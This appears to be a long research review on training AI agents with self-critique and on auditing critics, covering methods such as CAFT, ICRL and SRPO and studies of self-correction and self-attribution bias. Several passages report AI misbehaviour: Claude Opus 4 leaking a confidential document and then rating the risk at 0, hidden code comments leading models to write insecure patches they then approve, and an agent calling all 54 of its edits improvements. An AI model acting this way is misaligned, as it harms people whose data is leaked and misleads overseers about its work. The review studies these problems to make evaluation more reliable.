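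| WebShop | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 62.6 |
| WebShop | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 37.1 | 58.9 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 57.9 | 61.0 |

Training on critiques alone beat training on corrections alone in all eight comparisons, by 5.0 points on average. Without Nemotron's 17.7-point difference on WebShop, the average is 3.1 points.

The two conditions may overlap, though. A critique such as "I searched without the requested colour" already implies the correction. For τ²-Bench, the paper's appendix also defines the critique as the critic's whole analysis, including the corrected action, although the main text says critique-only training leaves that action out. If the code followed the appendix, the comparison measures what an explanation adds to the correction.

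Copying the critic's own attempts was much less reliable. On WebShop, it lowered the three smaller students' success rates to 15% to 19%, because they kept searching and never bought anything. CAFT was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After 300 steps of GRPO on τ²-Bench, Nemotron scored about five points higher when it started from CAFT than when it started from the untrained model or from copied attempts.

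Another result suggests that students learn to avoid mainly the mistakes the critic notices. Zeng and colleagues let the critic replace flagged actions during testing. On WebShop, Nemotron needed 2.7 corrections per attempt after CAFT, down from 6.0, but its success rate with those corrections fell from 81% to 75%. The other two small students showed the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the errors the critic missed had become more damaging.

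### The critic had the reference answers

When Gemma 4 31B is the student, it learns from critiques of its own steps. CAFT raised its success rate from 65.1% to 69.4% on τ²-Bench and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. Training on corrected actions alone raised the WebShop rate by 6.5 points, 1.4 less than CAFT. On τ²-Bench, CAFT's lead over this simpler method was 2.7 points. Each lead has a standard error of about two points if the test attempts are independent, so it is uncertain how much training on the critique text helps when a model critiques itself.

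Gemma also had privileged information when it wrote these critiques. On τ²-Bench, it saw the reference actions, the grading criteria and the customer's hidden instructions. On WebShop, it saw the product the agent was supposed to buy. The WebShop prompt told Gemma to justify its critiques using only what the agent could see, which should keep the student from learning to cite facts it won't have.

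Zeng and colleagues tested how much this information mattered by having Gemma critique the three smaller students' τ²-Bench attempts again without it.

| Student | Untrained | Critic without privileged information | Critic with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 44.7 | 52.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 57.7 | 60.3 |

Removing the privileged information lowered performance by 7.5 points on average, about half of the total gain from CAFT. Keeping that information but replacing the detailed instructions with minimal ones lowered performance by only 2.7 points.

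The students still gained 7.3 points on average from the uninformed critic, but that critic was a much larger model than any of them. Zeng and colleagues showed that a model can learn from explaining its own mistakes when it has the reference answer, but they didn't test self-critique without privileged information.

Even the informed gain may not last. After a second round of attempts, critiques and training, Gemma 4 31B fell back to 65.4% on τ²-Bench, almost its untrained score. On WebShop, it rose slightly to 62.1%.

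### Learning from unaided retrospection

*Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (Light, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing unaided self-critique. Its method, ROFT, trains software agents only on their own accounts of their attempts. After each attempt, the model writes four short texts that identify an important assumption or decision, the evidence for or against it, and any correction. Training makes the model more likely to write these texts and never directly rewards an action. Each text critiques the whole attempt rather than individual steps.

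The agent, Qwen3.5-4B, was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. ROFT raised its success rate from 44.2% to 49.2% after 20 updates, while GRPO reached 48.0% after 40. ROFT did equally well when the model wrote its accounts without being told whether the final solution had passed, so the gain didn't depend on a reference answer or a final verdict.

However, the agent could run code and tests during each attempt, and the error messages gave it evidence about its mistakes. An agent that misreads a shopping request may get no such evidence. Light and colleagues also used test results to select training problems that the model solved only some of the time.

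ROFT may still provide some step-level credit. Light and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra label the steps in a fixed set of attempts as correct or incorrect. After ten updates, ROFT had made 32% of the correct steps more likely, compared with 21% of the incorrect ones. For GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%.

Light and colleagues also trained on single problems that the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. The success rate reached 1.75% on one problem and 3.29% on another. This is weak evidence of learning from failures alone, because a model with a constant 1.75% success rate would fail all 64 attempts about a third of the time.

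### ICRL rewards advice that works

*ICRL* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) trains one model in two roles, solver and critic. The solver attempts the task. If it fails, the critic reads the failed attempt and writes a few tips, and the solver starts again with the tips in its prompt. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the new attempt succeeds. Otherwise, its reward is the change in the solver's reward from the first attempt to the second. On ALFWorld, that change is always zero because failed attempts score zero.

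The solver must eventually manage without tips, so training removes them from the prompt and treats the second attempt as an answer to the original task. It multiplies the update for each token by

w = π(token | task) / π(token | task, tips)

with a maximum of 2. Both probabilities also depend on the earlier part of the attempt. Suppose the tips raise the probability of going to the microwave from 0.2 to 0.8, so w is 0.25. If they don't affect the probability of taking the egg, w is 1 for that action.

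Choosing the microwave is the action the tips changed most, and it gets the smallest update because the solver now chooses it four times as often. The smaller weight cancels the extra repetitions. The weights don't correct for how often the solver reaches each state, so the tips can still help by taking it to useful states and successful endings that it would rarely reach alone.

Retries can also provide a training signal when all eight first attempts fail. If two of the eight retries succeed, the solver has two successes in 16 attempts. Each success then gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success in eight attempts would get. ICRL computes the critic's advantages separately because a reward for good advice isn't comparable with a reward for completing the task.

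The table gives results without tips at test time. The average also includes four sets of search questions. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that uses the model's own critiques but doesn't train the critic.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 81.0 | 63.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Critique-GRPO | 91.5 | 72.5 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | ICRL | 92.5 | 74.5 | 57.0 |
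| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 82.5 | 71.5 | 52.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Critique-GRPO | 90.5 | 73.5 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | ICRL | 90.5 | 76.0 | 57.8 |

The gains remain without the tips, but ICRL leads Critique-GRPO by only about one point on average. A method that uses no critiques and gradually raises the agent's step limit reached 91.0% on ALFWorld with the 8B model. Removing the weight w from ICRL lowered success by 2.5 points on ALFWorld and 3 on WebShop. None of the ablations keeps the ICRL critic frozen, so it's unclear how much rewarding the critic contributes.

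The trained critic gives concise, useful advice. When the 8B solver could retry with its tips, success rose from 90.5% to 95.0% on ALFWorld and from 76.0% to 78.5% on WebShop. A separate 20B critic did about as well, with 95.0% and 79.0%, but wrote more than ten times as much text. The test did not include retries without tips, so some of the improvement may come from having a second chance.

The critic is rewarded when the agent succeeds after getting its advice, whether or not its diagnosis is true. In one ALFWorld example, the agent had to cool an apple but tried to do it at the sink. The critic advised it to put the apple in the fridge and then take it out. The game has a dedicated command for cooling an object with an appliance, so the critic named the right appliance but described the wrong procedure. It still received a reward of 1.

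### SRPO rescores the agent's own words

SRPO, which Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, presented at ICML, gives the critic no reward at all. The model attempts a task, learns the outcome and writes a reflection of two to five bullet points. It then attempts the task again without seeing the reflection. A copy of the same model, with the reflection in its prompt, scores each token of this new attempt:

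r = log π(token | task, reflection) − log π(token | task)

The advantage is r minus its average over the attempt. If the reflection raises the probability of going to the microwave from 0.2 to 0.6, r is +1.10. If it lowers the probability of putting the egg in the fridge from 0.3 to 0.05, r is −1.79.

AgentOPSD makes the same comparison with stored advice, but there the outcome determines whether an attempt's advantages are positive or negative. In SRPO, the outcome affects training only through the reflection. The advantages in every attempt add up to zero, so a success gets no more credit overall than a failure. The reflection concerns an earlier attempt, so it may contain a warning about the fridge when the agent's new mistake is losing the egg in a cabinet.

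In the method Liu, Shi and colleagues describe in their full paper, the model trains only on its unguided attempts. It can also make attempts guided by a reflection to check that the reflection helps. The abstract on the ICML website describes these guided attempts as the training targets, but the full paper corrects this.

With Qwen3-8B, SRPO reached 64.7% on WebShop and 76.8% on ALFWorld, averaged over five runs, compared with 51.2% and 62.7% for GRPO. But in Lin and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO with the same model scored 71.5% and 82.5%, higher than SRPO. The set-ups differ, since the untrained model solved 42.3% of WebShop tasks in the SRPO experiments and 2.0% in Lin and colleagues'. Still, SRPO's large lead over GRPO may partly reflect a weak baseline.

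The controls give better evidence that the content of the reflections matters. Liu, Shi and colleagues changed the text that the scoring copy received:

| Text in the scoring prompt | WebShop success |
|---|---|
| Reflection on the same task | 64.7% |
| Fixed general advice | 57.2% |
| Only whether the earlier attempt was correct | 56.8% |
| Reflection on a different task | 55.8% |
| Reflection with its words shuffled | 55.4% |
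| No added text | 54.2% |

Reflections on other tasks had nearly the same length and format, so the nine-point difference suggests that the model uses what the reflection says about the task. In the last row, no text is added, so the two probabilities are equal, every r is zero, and the formula gives the model nothing to learn. Some other part of the training must account for the 12-point rise from the untrained model's 42.3%.

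*Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual steps. The scoring copy receives a reflection on each step, everything that happened afterwards, and examples and lessons from other attempts. Training moves the agent's probabilities towards those of the scoring copy. This improved success by up to 59.7% relative to the untrained model, but scores on search questions changed little. The gain comes from all the added information together, so we can't tell how much the reflections contributed.

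Liu, Shi and colleagues call SRPO's training signal "unhackable" because a token gets more credit only when the reflection-guided copy assigns it a higher probability. But the copy can be wrong even when the correct answer was supplied. In the paper's example, the question is how many whole ice cubes remain in a frying pan after three minutes, and the model answers 20. The reflection prompt then gives the correct option, zero, and instructs the model to write a tip that doesn't reveal it. The model's reflection repeats that the total is 20 and adds that the cubes stay in the pan unless the question mentions melting. Scoring new attempts with this reflection would tend to reinforce the original mistake.

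## Why models misjudge their own steps

An agent usually takes an action because it expects the action to help. If it then judges the action with the same knowledge and reasoning, it will usually approve, and its approval adds little information. A self-critique is worth training on only if it draws on something the original choice didn't, such as a later observation, a test result or more careful reasoning.

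### When checking is easier than doing

The usual argument for self-critique is that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In a satisfiability puzzle, for example, the solver has to set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Thirty variables allow about a billion combinations, but checking one takes a single pass through the formula. A model that often fails to find a solution could still be good at recognizing that its answer is wrong.

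In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to review their own answers without outside feedback. On satisfiability puzzles, reviewing removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 75.6% to 93.6%. Haiku could evidently recognise a correct solution, because it lost none of the puzzles it had already solved. A second attempt alone could also have raised its score, but an independent one with a 75.6% success rate would have lost about a quarter of those puzzles.

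The same model gained nothing from reviewing its answers to multiple-choice questions in BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. Reviewing changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Across the BBEH tasks, gains tended to be larger where two other language models rated the answers easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

An agent's environment can also check its work. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied what agents do after their first mistake. In software tasks, the agents' reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal tasks, where agents work through a command line, they usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the higher success rate in software to tests, which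 expose an error and then confirm the fix. But they call the comparison directional, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

Checking a step is no easier than taking it when both depend on a fact the model lacks. Suppose a customer wants shoes in US size 9, and the agent wrongly believes that this is European size 44. It selects 44, then approves the choice on review because it still holds that belief. Thinking for longer won't correct the error unless the agent opens the size chart.

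### Two findings from 2023

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) prompted models three times, first to answer a question, then to review the answer for problems, and then to answer again using the review. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test questions and the other models answered 200.

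| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

After reviewing its own answers, GPT-4 had 13 fewer correct out of 200. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review, partly because the wrong options often looked relevant and the request to review made the model more likely to switch to another option.

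Earlier papers had found gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, the model revises only its wrong answers, so accuracy can't fall. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K rose to 97.5% this way.

Huang and colleagues found two other ways to make self-correction look better than it is. One is to give the baseline less computation. A debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.0% accuracy using nine responses, but a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The other is to start from a poor prompt. On a constrained writing task, reviewing raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. A clearer initial prompt raised it to 81.8 without any review, and reviewing then lowered it to 75.1.

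In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding mistakes separately from fixing them. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. For four of the five kinds, at least three people checked each solution and marked the first wrong step, with almost perfect agreement. A program marked most of the solutions to the fifth kind.

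Five models then had to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, reaching 52.9% accuracy when it judged each step separately. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, reached 24.7% at best. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was, its answers improved on all five kinds of problem. Giving the location is a large hint, because the model also learns that a mistake exists, but the result still suggests that the main difficulty was finding the error.

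Models that made more separate judgements of steps found more of the real mistakes but also reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. These false reports matter more for agents, which take more steps. A critic that wrongly flags 2% of good steps will flag at least one step in about 64% of flawless 50-step attempts.

### What newer models do better

Self-review no longer reliably makes reasoning worse. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Tianzhu Zhang (2026) tested 29 open-weight models, including several trained for reasoning. Self-review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

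Some of the gains are suspiciously large. Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but this model normally scores much higher on its first attempt. The review may mostly have made up for a poor first prompt, as in the 2023 writing task.

Whether reviewing helps depends partly on how good the first answers are:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

When a model reviews its own answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers it corrects, and the harm rate is the share of correct answers it spoils. On GSM8K, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B got 79.5% of its first answers right. Its review had a recovery rate of 48.1% and a harm rate of 4.2%, which raised accuracy by 6.5 points. With the same two rates and a first-answer accuracy of 95%, the review would lower accuracy by 1.6 points.

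When a critic labels an agent's steps during training, its flags become less reliable as the agent makes fewer mistakes, even if the critic is as good as before. Suppose it catches half of the bad steps and wrongly flags 4% of the good ones. If a fifth of all steps are bad, about three quarters of its flags are right. Once training has reduced the share of bad steps to 5%, only about 40% are right.

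Models still struggle to find the first mistake in a long attempt. Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on failed runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best model found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. The runs average about 30 steps, so these rates are much better than guessing. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs. The annotators sometimes disagreed, so a few of the misses may be defensible.

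Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting whether a run contains a mistake is much easier than locating it, but their scores in the two coding domains are weak evidence for this. The best F1 scores for detection were 69.9% on software runs and 88.2% on terminal runs, while a judge that flagged every run would score 67.5% and 85.7%. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the software runs that contained a mistake and, I estimate from its precision, about 55% of those that didn't.

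On terminal runs, it flagged 98% of the faulty ones and about 80% of the sound ones.

Longer attempts are harder to judge. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests critics on tool-using agents, accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower on the longest quarter of attempts. Gemini's accuracy held up fairly well only with its reasoning mode on.

All these agent tests use attempts by other agents. A model that judges its own steps faces a further problem.

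### The same action in a different turn

A chat model reads a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or its own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn) / (accuracy with it in the user's turn)

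On maths problems with inserted errors, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 97.4% of the time when the error was in the user's turn and 65.5% when it was in the model's own turn. This relative drop of about 33% is the model's "blind spot". The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui traces this to their training data, which often includes words that introduce a correction, such as "Wait", while ordinary instruction data rarely does. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the mistake reduced the open models' average blind spot by 89%.

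In Tsui's test, nobody asks the model to check anything. *Self-Attribution Bias*, by Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, published in March 2026, covers the case closer to step-level critique, in which the model has to rate an action. The experiments used ten models and three arrangements:

- The action appears in a user's message in a new conversation.
- The model produces the action and rates it in the same turn.
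- The action appears in one of the model's earlier turns, and the user then asks for a rating.

In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software problems and rated their correctness, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, was 0.99 when models rated patches in a new conversation, 0.89 when they did so in the same turn, and 0.92 in a later turn. These figures aren't averages over all ten models.

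Accuracy fell mainly because bad patches received higher ratings. Good patches already had high ratings and gained less. This is the worst kind of error for training, because a critic is meant to catch bad steps.

The bias also affected judgements of safety. In one experiment, comments hidden in the code led models to write insecure patches. Models were up to five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as their own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 after it had leaked the document. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

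Where the action appeared in the conversation affected the rating much more than what the prompt said about its author. In new conversations, telling a model that it or another model had written the patch usually changed the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The researchers didn't test whether a disclaimer would remove the bias when the action stays in the model's own turn.

The effect was also strongest for actions the model had produced itself. When the patches came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as the critic's own. A developer who tests a critic on another model's recorded actions could therefore miss the problem.

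Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget had no consistent effect on the bias when it rated insecure code. This is compatible with Tsui's results, because a reasoning model may correct an error while working on a problem and still overrate the finished action. The bias experiments used short, simple interactions, so the size of the bias in a 50-step attempt is unknown.

### Moving the critique to a fresh conversation

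The practical remedy is to copy the task, the relevant history and the action into a user message in a new conversation, and ask for the critique there. Self-Guide is more exposed to the bias than StraTA and CAFT because it critiques steps mid-conversation, although this also depends on whether its prompt presents the history as text or as the agent's earlier turns.

Starting a fresh conversation for each critique takes more compute because the critic must process the history again. If it does this after each of 50 steps, it processes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 steps of text, compared with 50 for a single review at the end. Reusing stored computation for the shared history can reduce this. A single review at the end comes too late to guide the agent during the attempt.

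Developers also have to decide whether to show the critic the agent's written reasoning. If the agent mistakenly wrote that European size 44 is US size 9, the critic may accept the claim. Without the reasoning, though, it may not see why an odd-looking step made sense. Showing the critic only the actions and observations at first makes its critique more independent, and developers can then test whether adding the reasoning improves it.

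### What a fresh conversation doesn't fix

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour text in its own style. Wataoka and colleagues, cited by Khullar and colleagues, trace it to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and they find their own text predictable. This preference can remain when an action is copied into a new conversation, since its wording is unchanged. Showing the critic only the agent's commands, without its prose, should help. A critic from a different model family may also help, since models tend to favour the output of related models too.

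A model can be right to prefer its own answers, because a stronger model may write better ones. Self-attribution bias is easier to identify, because tests for it can keep the action the same and change only where it appears in the conversation.

In the shoe example, the problem is shared ignorance, as the critic lacks the same fact as the agent. Tsui's data suggest that this is common, at least in small models. Tsui took errors that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and presented them to the same models as text from a user. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. They may have noticed more errors than they could fix, and some of the problems were very hard. Even without the two hardest sets of maths problems, though, the best result was only 12.5%.

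When the critic and the agent lack the same knowledge, the critic needs more information, such as the reference answers that accounted for about half of CAFT's gain. A critic can also share the agent's wrong idea of what counts as progress, as the models that praised useless inventory checks probably did. Moving the critique to a new conversation wouldn't fix that.

### When an agent mistakes stagnation for progress

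In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (July 2026) tested what happens when an agent can't observe the effect of its work. The agent repeatedly edited a website to increase signups. A simulator calculated the number of signups from four features of the site, including page size and the number of steps needed to sign up. The agent couldn't access the simulator.

After each edit, one of three evaluators decided whether to keep it. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger model that read the edited files, the changes and its own past decisions. The third kept only edits that increased the simulator's count of signups. Each evaluator was used in three runs of six edits, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

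| Evaluator | Accepted edits that didn't increase signups | Highest signups | Final signups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulator | 0%, by definition | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits were improvements. It had made each edit because it expected the edit to work, and its claim only repeated that expectation.

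In one run, the agent reported six improvements in a row, but only the first three edits raised signups. Those edits removed steps and made the page clearer, and signups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an email box and a named testimonial. These are standard marketing ideas, but each one reduced signups, which fell to 91.

The stronger model accepted five of the eight helpful edits and four of the ten harmful ones. With so few edits, its decisions are hard to distinguish from chance. It could detect that a testimonial made the page longer, but could not predict how the simulated users would respond.

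Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with five visible requirements, such as having exactly three signup steps. The stronger model could check these in the files, and it no longer accepted any edit that failed to help. It still accepted useless edits half the time when it relied on the agent's report, so its accuracy depended on seeing the evidence directly.

The study used one agent model, and the size of the differences depends on the simulator's assumptions. The study also shows that external evidence can measure the wrong thing. When the agent removed email verification, the simulator counted more signups and scored the edit as an improvement. The stronger model had rejected the edit because it would let in unverified users.

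## Testing critiques before training on them

A critic that can't tell good steps from bad ones may still write confident, sensible-looking judgements. Before training on those judgements, developers can measure how often the critic is wrong on attempts by the agent they intend to train.

### The audit, in order

1. Sample attempts from the current policy, including successes and failures. Run the critic on them exactly as training will, with the same prompt, the same information and the same place in the conversation.
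2. Label the steps using a source independent of the critic, such as people, a program that checks the environment, or reruns of the task. A stronger model is cheaper, but it can share the critic's mistakes.
3. Calculate two rates separately: the share of correct steps that the critic approves and the share of wrong steps that it flags.
4. Break down the errors by type of action. A critic with good overall rates could still approve every useless inventory check, and training would then reinforce that habit.
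5. Repeat the audit as training changes the policy, because the agent will start to make different mistakes.

The number of labels the audit needs usually depends on how often steps are wrong. With 50 wrong steps, the estimated share that the critic catches has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. If a fifth of all steps are wrong, finding 50 takes about 250 labelled steps. Once training has reduced the error rate to 5%, it takes about 1,000. Steps from the same attempt often share a problem, so it is better to label a few steps from many attempts than every step from a few.

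Published audits usually cover only part of this. Xue and colleagues audited StraTA's critic at two points in training but relied on another model's labels. Yin and colleagues scored Self-Credit's citations only after training.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Most steps are usually correct, so a critic that approves everything can look accurate. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to solve maths problems and judge each reasoning step right after writing it. The model first learned from 5,056 solutions with critiques by GPT-5. After this first stage, its critic recognised 94.3% of correct steps but only 31.1% of wrong ones.

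Reinforcement learning then rewarded the critic for judging the final answer correctly. This reward trained only the model's critiques, and a separate reward trained its reasoning. Afterwards, the critic recognised 85.1% of correct steps and 57.3% of wrong ones. The same training without the critique reward left both rates almost unchanged.

About 20% of the steps were wrong. The table shows what these rates would mean for 10,000 steps, of which 2,000 are wrong.

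| | Critic before reinforcement learning | Critic after critique training | Approving everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps flagged | 622 | 1,146 | 0 |
| Correct steps flagged | 456 | 1,192 | 0 |
| Overall accuracy | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 58% | 49% | – |

The trained critic catches almost twice as many wrong steps, but overall accuracy falls slightly. Slightly more than half of its flags are now mistaken, so training that penalised every flagged step would penalise more correct steps than wrong ones.

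Much of the improvement may come from the critic flagging steps more readily. Suppose the critic flags a step when an internal score passes a threshold, and the scores for correct and wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width. If the original critic had flagged correct steps as often as the trained one does, it would have caught about 52% of the wrong steps. On this rough estimate, only about five of the 26 points gained come from being better at telling wrong steps from correct ones. Where a critic gives a probability instead of a yes or no, a developer can get the other 21 or so points by lowering the threshold for a flag.

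The choice of labelling model also affects how accurate the critic's flags appear. GPT-5-mini supplied the labels in this test, and Xu and colleagues relabelled one of the five problem sets with Claude Opus 4.7. The two sets of labels matched on 88% of steps, but GPT-5-mini marked 19.2% of steps as wrong and Claude only 10.1%. The critic's F1 score, which combines its two recognition rates, hardly changed (71.0% with one set of labels, 71.4% with the other). But the share of its flags that were right works out at about 48% with GPT-5-mini's labels and 27% with Claude's.

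### Whether a better critic trains a better model

A critic that does better on such a test may still not be useful for training. Xu and colleagues also added the critic's step verdicts to the reward. The model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48.4% to 49.6%, but its chance of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts fell from 67.6% to 67.1%. They concluded that this dense reward gave no robust gain. They trained each version only once, on mathematics, so the result could differ with another reward formula or on an agent task.

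The evidence that accuracy matters is better for judges of whole attempts. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of three judges with human labels, then trained a phone agent with rewards from each judge.

| Judge | Accuracy | Share of accepted attempts that really succeeded | Trained agent's best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
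| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

The most accurate judge produced the best agent. The other two judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 accepted fewer failures as successes, and its agent did slightly better than the other's. This fits the idea that rewarding failures does more damage than missing successes, but the evidence is weak because the two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training.

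### Comparing faulty runs with their clean originals

Instead of labelling an agent's mistakes, a developer can insert known ones into correct runs. The labels are then certain and cost nothing. But the share of inserted faults that a judge flags, its recall, can be high even if the judge can't see the faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, corrects for this with a measure called paired discrimination:

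paired discrimination = flag rate on runs with an inserted fault − flag rate on their clean originals

A judge that flags 60% of the faulty runs and 60% of the originals has a recall of 60% and a paired discrimination of zero.

The experiment simulated a customer-support desk. A scripted agent followed the correct procedure, which included checking the customer's eligibility before issuing a refund. Mohammadi then created 300 faulty runs, each with one of six kinds of fault. Four kinds left the final reply to the customer unchanged. For example, the agent could skip the eligibility check and still send the same message.

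One judge, Qwen2.5-14B, received only the customer's request and the final reply, which didn't show those four kinds of fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the kind. But it flagged the originals just as often, including 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, so its paired discrimination was zero. When Mohammadi repeated the test with newer software for running the model, recall on the same four kinds fell to 20–26%, although the judge's input had not changed.

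Mohammadi then varied what the judge saw and what the prompt asked it to do. The results below are for the faults that left the reply unchanged.

| The judge saw | The prompt asked it to | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | Judge the reply | 0 |
| Request and reply | Check each step | About 0 |
| Every step | Judge the reply | +0.69 |
| Every step | Check each step | +1.00 |

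The judge needed access to the steps, and it did best when the prompt included an instruction to check them one by one. When it had access to every step but was prompted to assess only the reply, it caught all the improper refunds but missed 44 of the 50 cases in which the agent had called the wrong tool.

Even the best version often missed one type of fault. In 50 runs, Mohammadi ended the agent's reply with one of four invented promises or claims, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription. In the original test, the step-checking judge flagged one of these sentences all eight times it appeared, but flagged the other three only once in 42 runs. An average over all types of fault would have hidden these misses.

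A smaller judge, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its recall was 99%, and its paired discrimination was about zero.

The same comparison works for single steps. A developer could take a successful attempt at the egg task, replace the walk to the microwave with a walk to the fridge, and compare how often the critic flags each action. Inserting useless inventory checks into good attempts would show whether the critic shares the bias towards such checks described earlier.

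### What scripted faults leave out

A scripted fault is usually a single mistake in an otherwise perfect run, while real mistakes often lead to others and can look more convincing. Mohammadi had Qwen2.5-14B run the support desk itself for 60 attempts, and a rule-based checker found problems in 13. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only six, compared with 44 of 50 scripted early stops. The seven it missed ended with replies that read as if the agent had resolved the case, and none of the scripted early stops did.

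Thirteen runs are too few for a precise estimate. But the agent and the judge were the same model in this test, which makes it closer to self-critique than the main experiment. Scripted faults also can't properly measure self-attribution bias, because the model didn't choose the faulty action.

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a true false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

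### Finding the decisive error in real runs

Human labels avoid the artificiality of scripted faults. *AgentProcessBench* has 8,509 labelled steps from 1,000 attempts by five models at tasks such as web research and customer service. Two people independently marked each step correct, neutral or wrong, and agreed on 89.1% of steps (kappa 0.77).

The best of the 20 models tested, Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on, matched the final human labels on 81.6% of steps. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 65.8% of attempts. The annotators had seen labels suggested by three other models, so a separate group relabelled 100 attempts without seeing those suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. On individual steps, the best model therefore agreed with the human labels almost as often as the second group did.

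Small models did much worse. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B matched 57.1% of the labels and Qwen3-4B matched 55.9%. Based on the benchmark's step counts, calling every step correct would match about 63%. Reasoning raised Qwen3-8B only to 63.2%. Many of the self-critique methods described earlier use models of about this size, so their critics may start out no more accurate than a critic that approves every step.

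Training can improve a small critic if human labels are available. Training a model with GRPO on 800 of the labelled attempts raised its accuracy on the other 200 from 55.3% to 74.6%. The 1,000 attempts cover only 200 tasks, so unless the split kept tasks separate, some of this gain could come from seeing other attempts at the same tasks.

The paper breaks down the errors of two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B, and both labeled too many steps correct. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, probably because the value of a search or an exploratory action often becomes clear only later.

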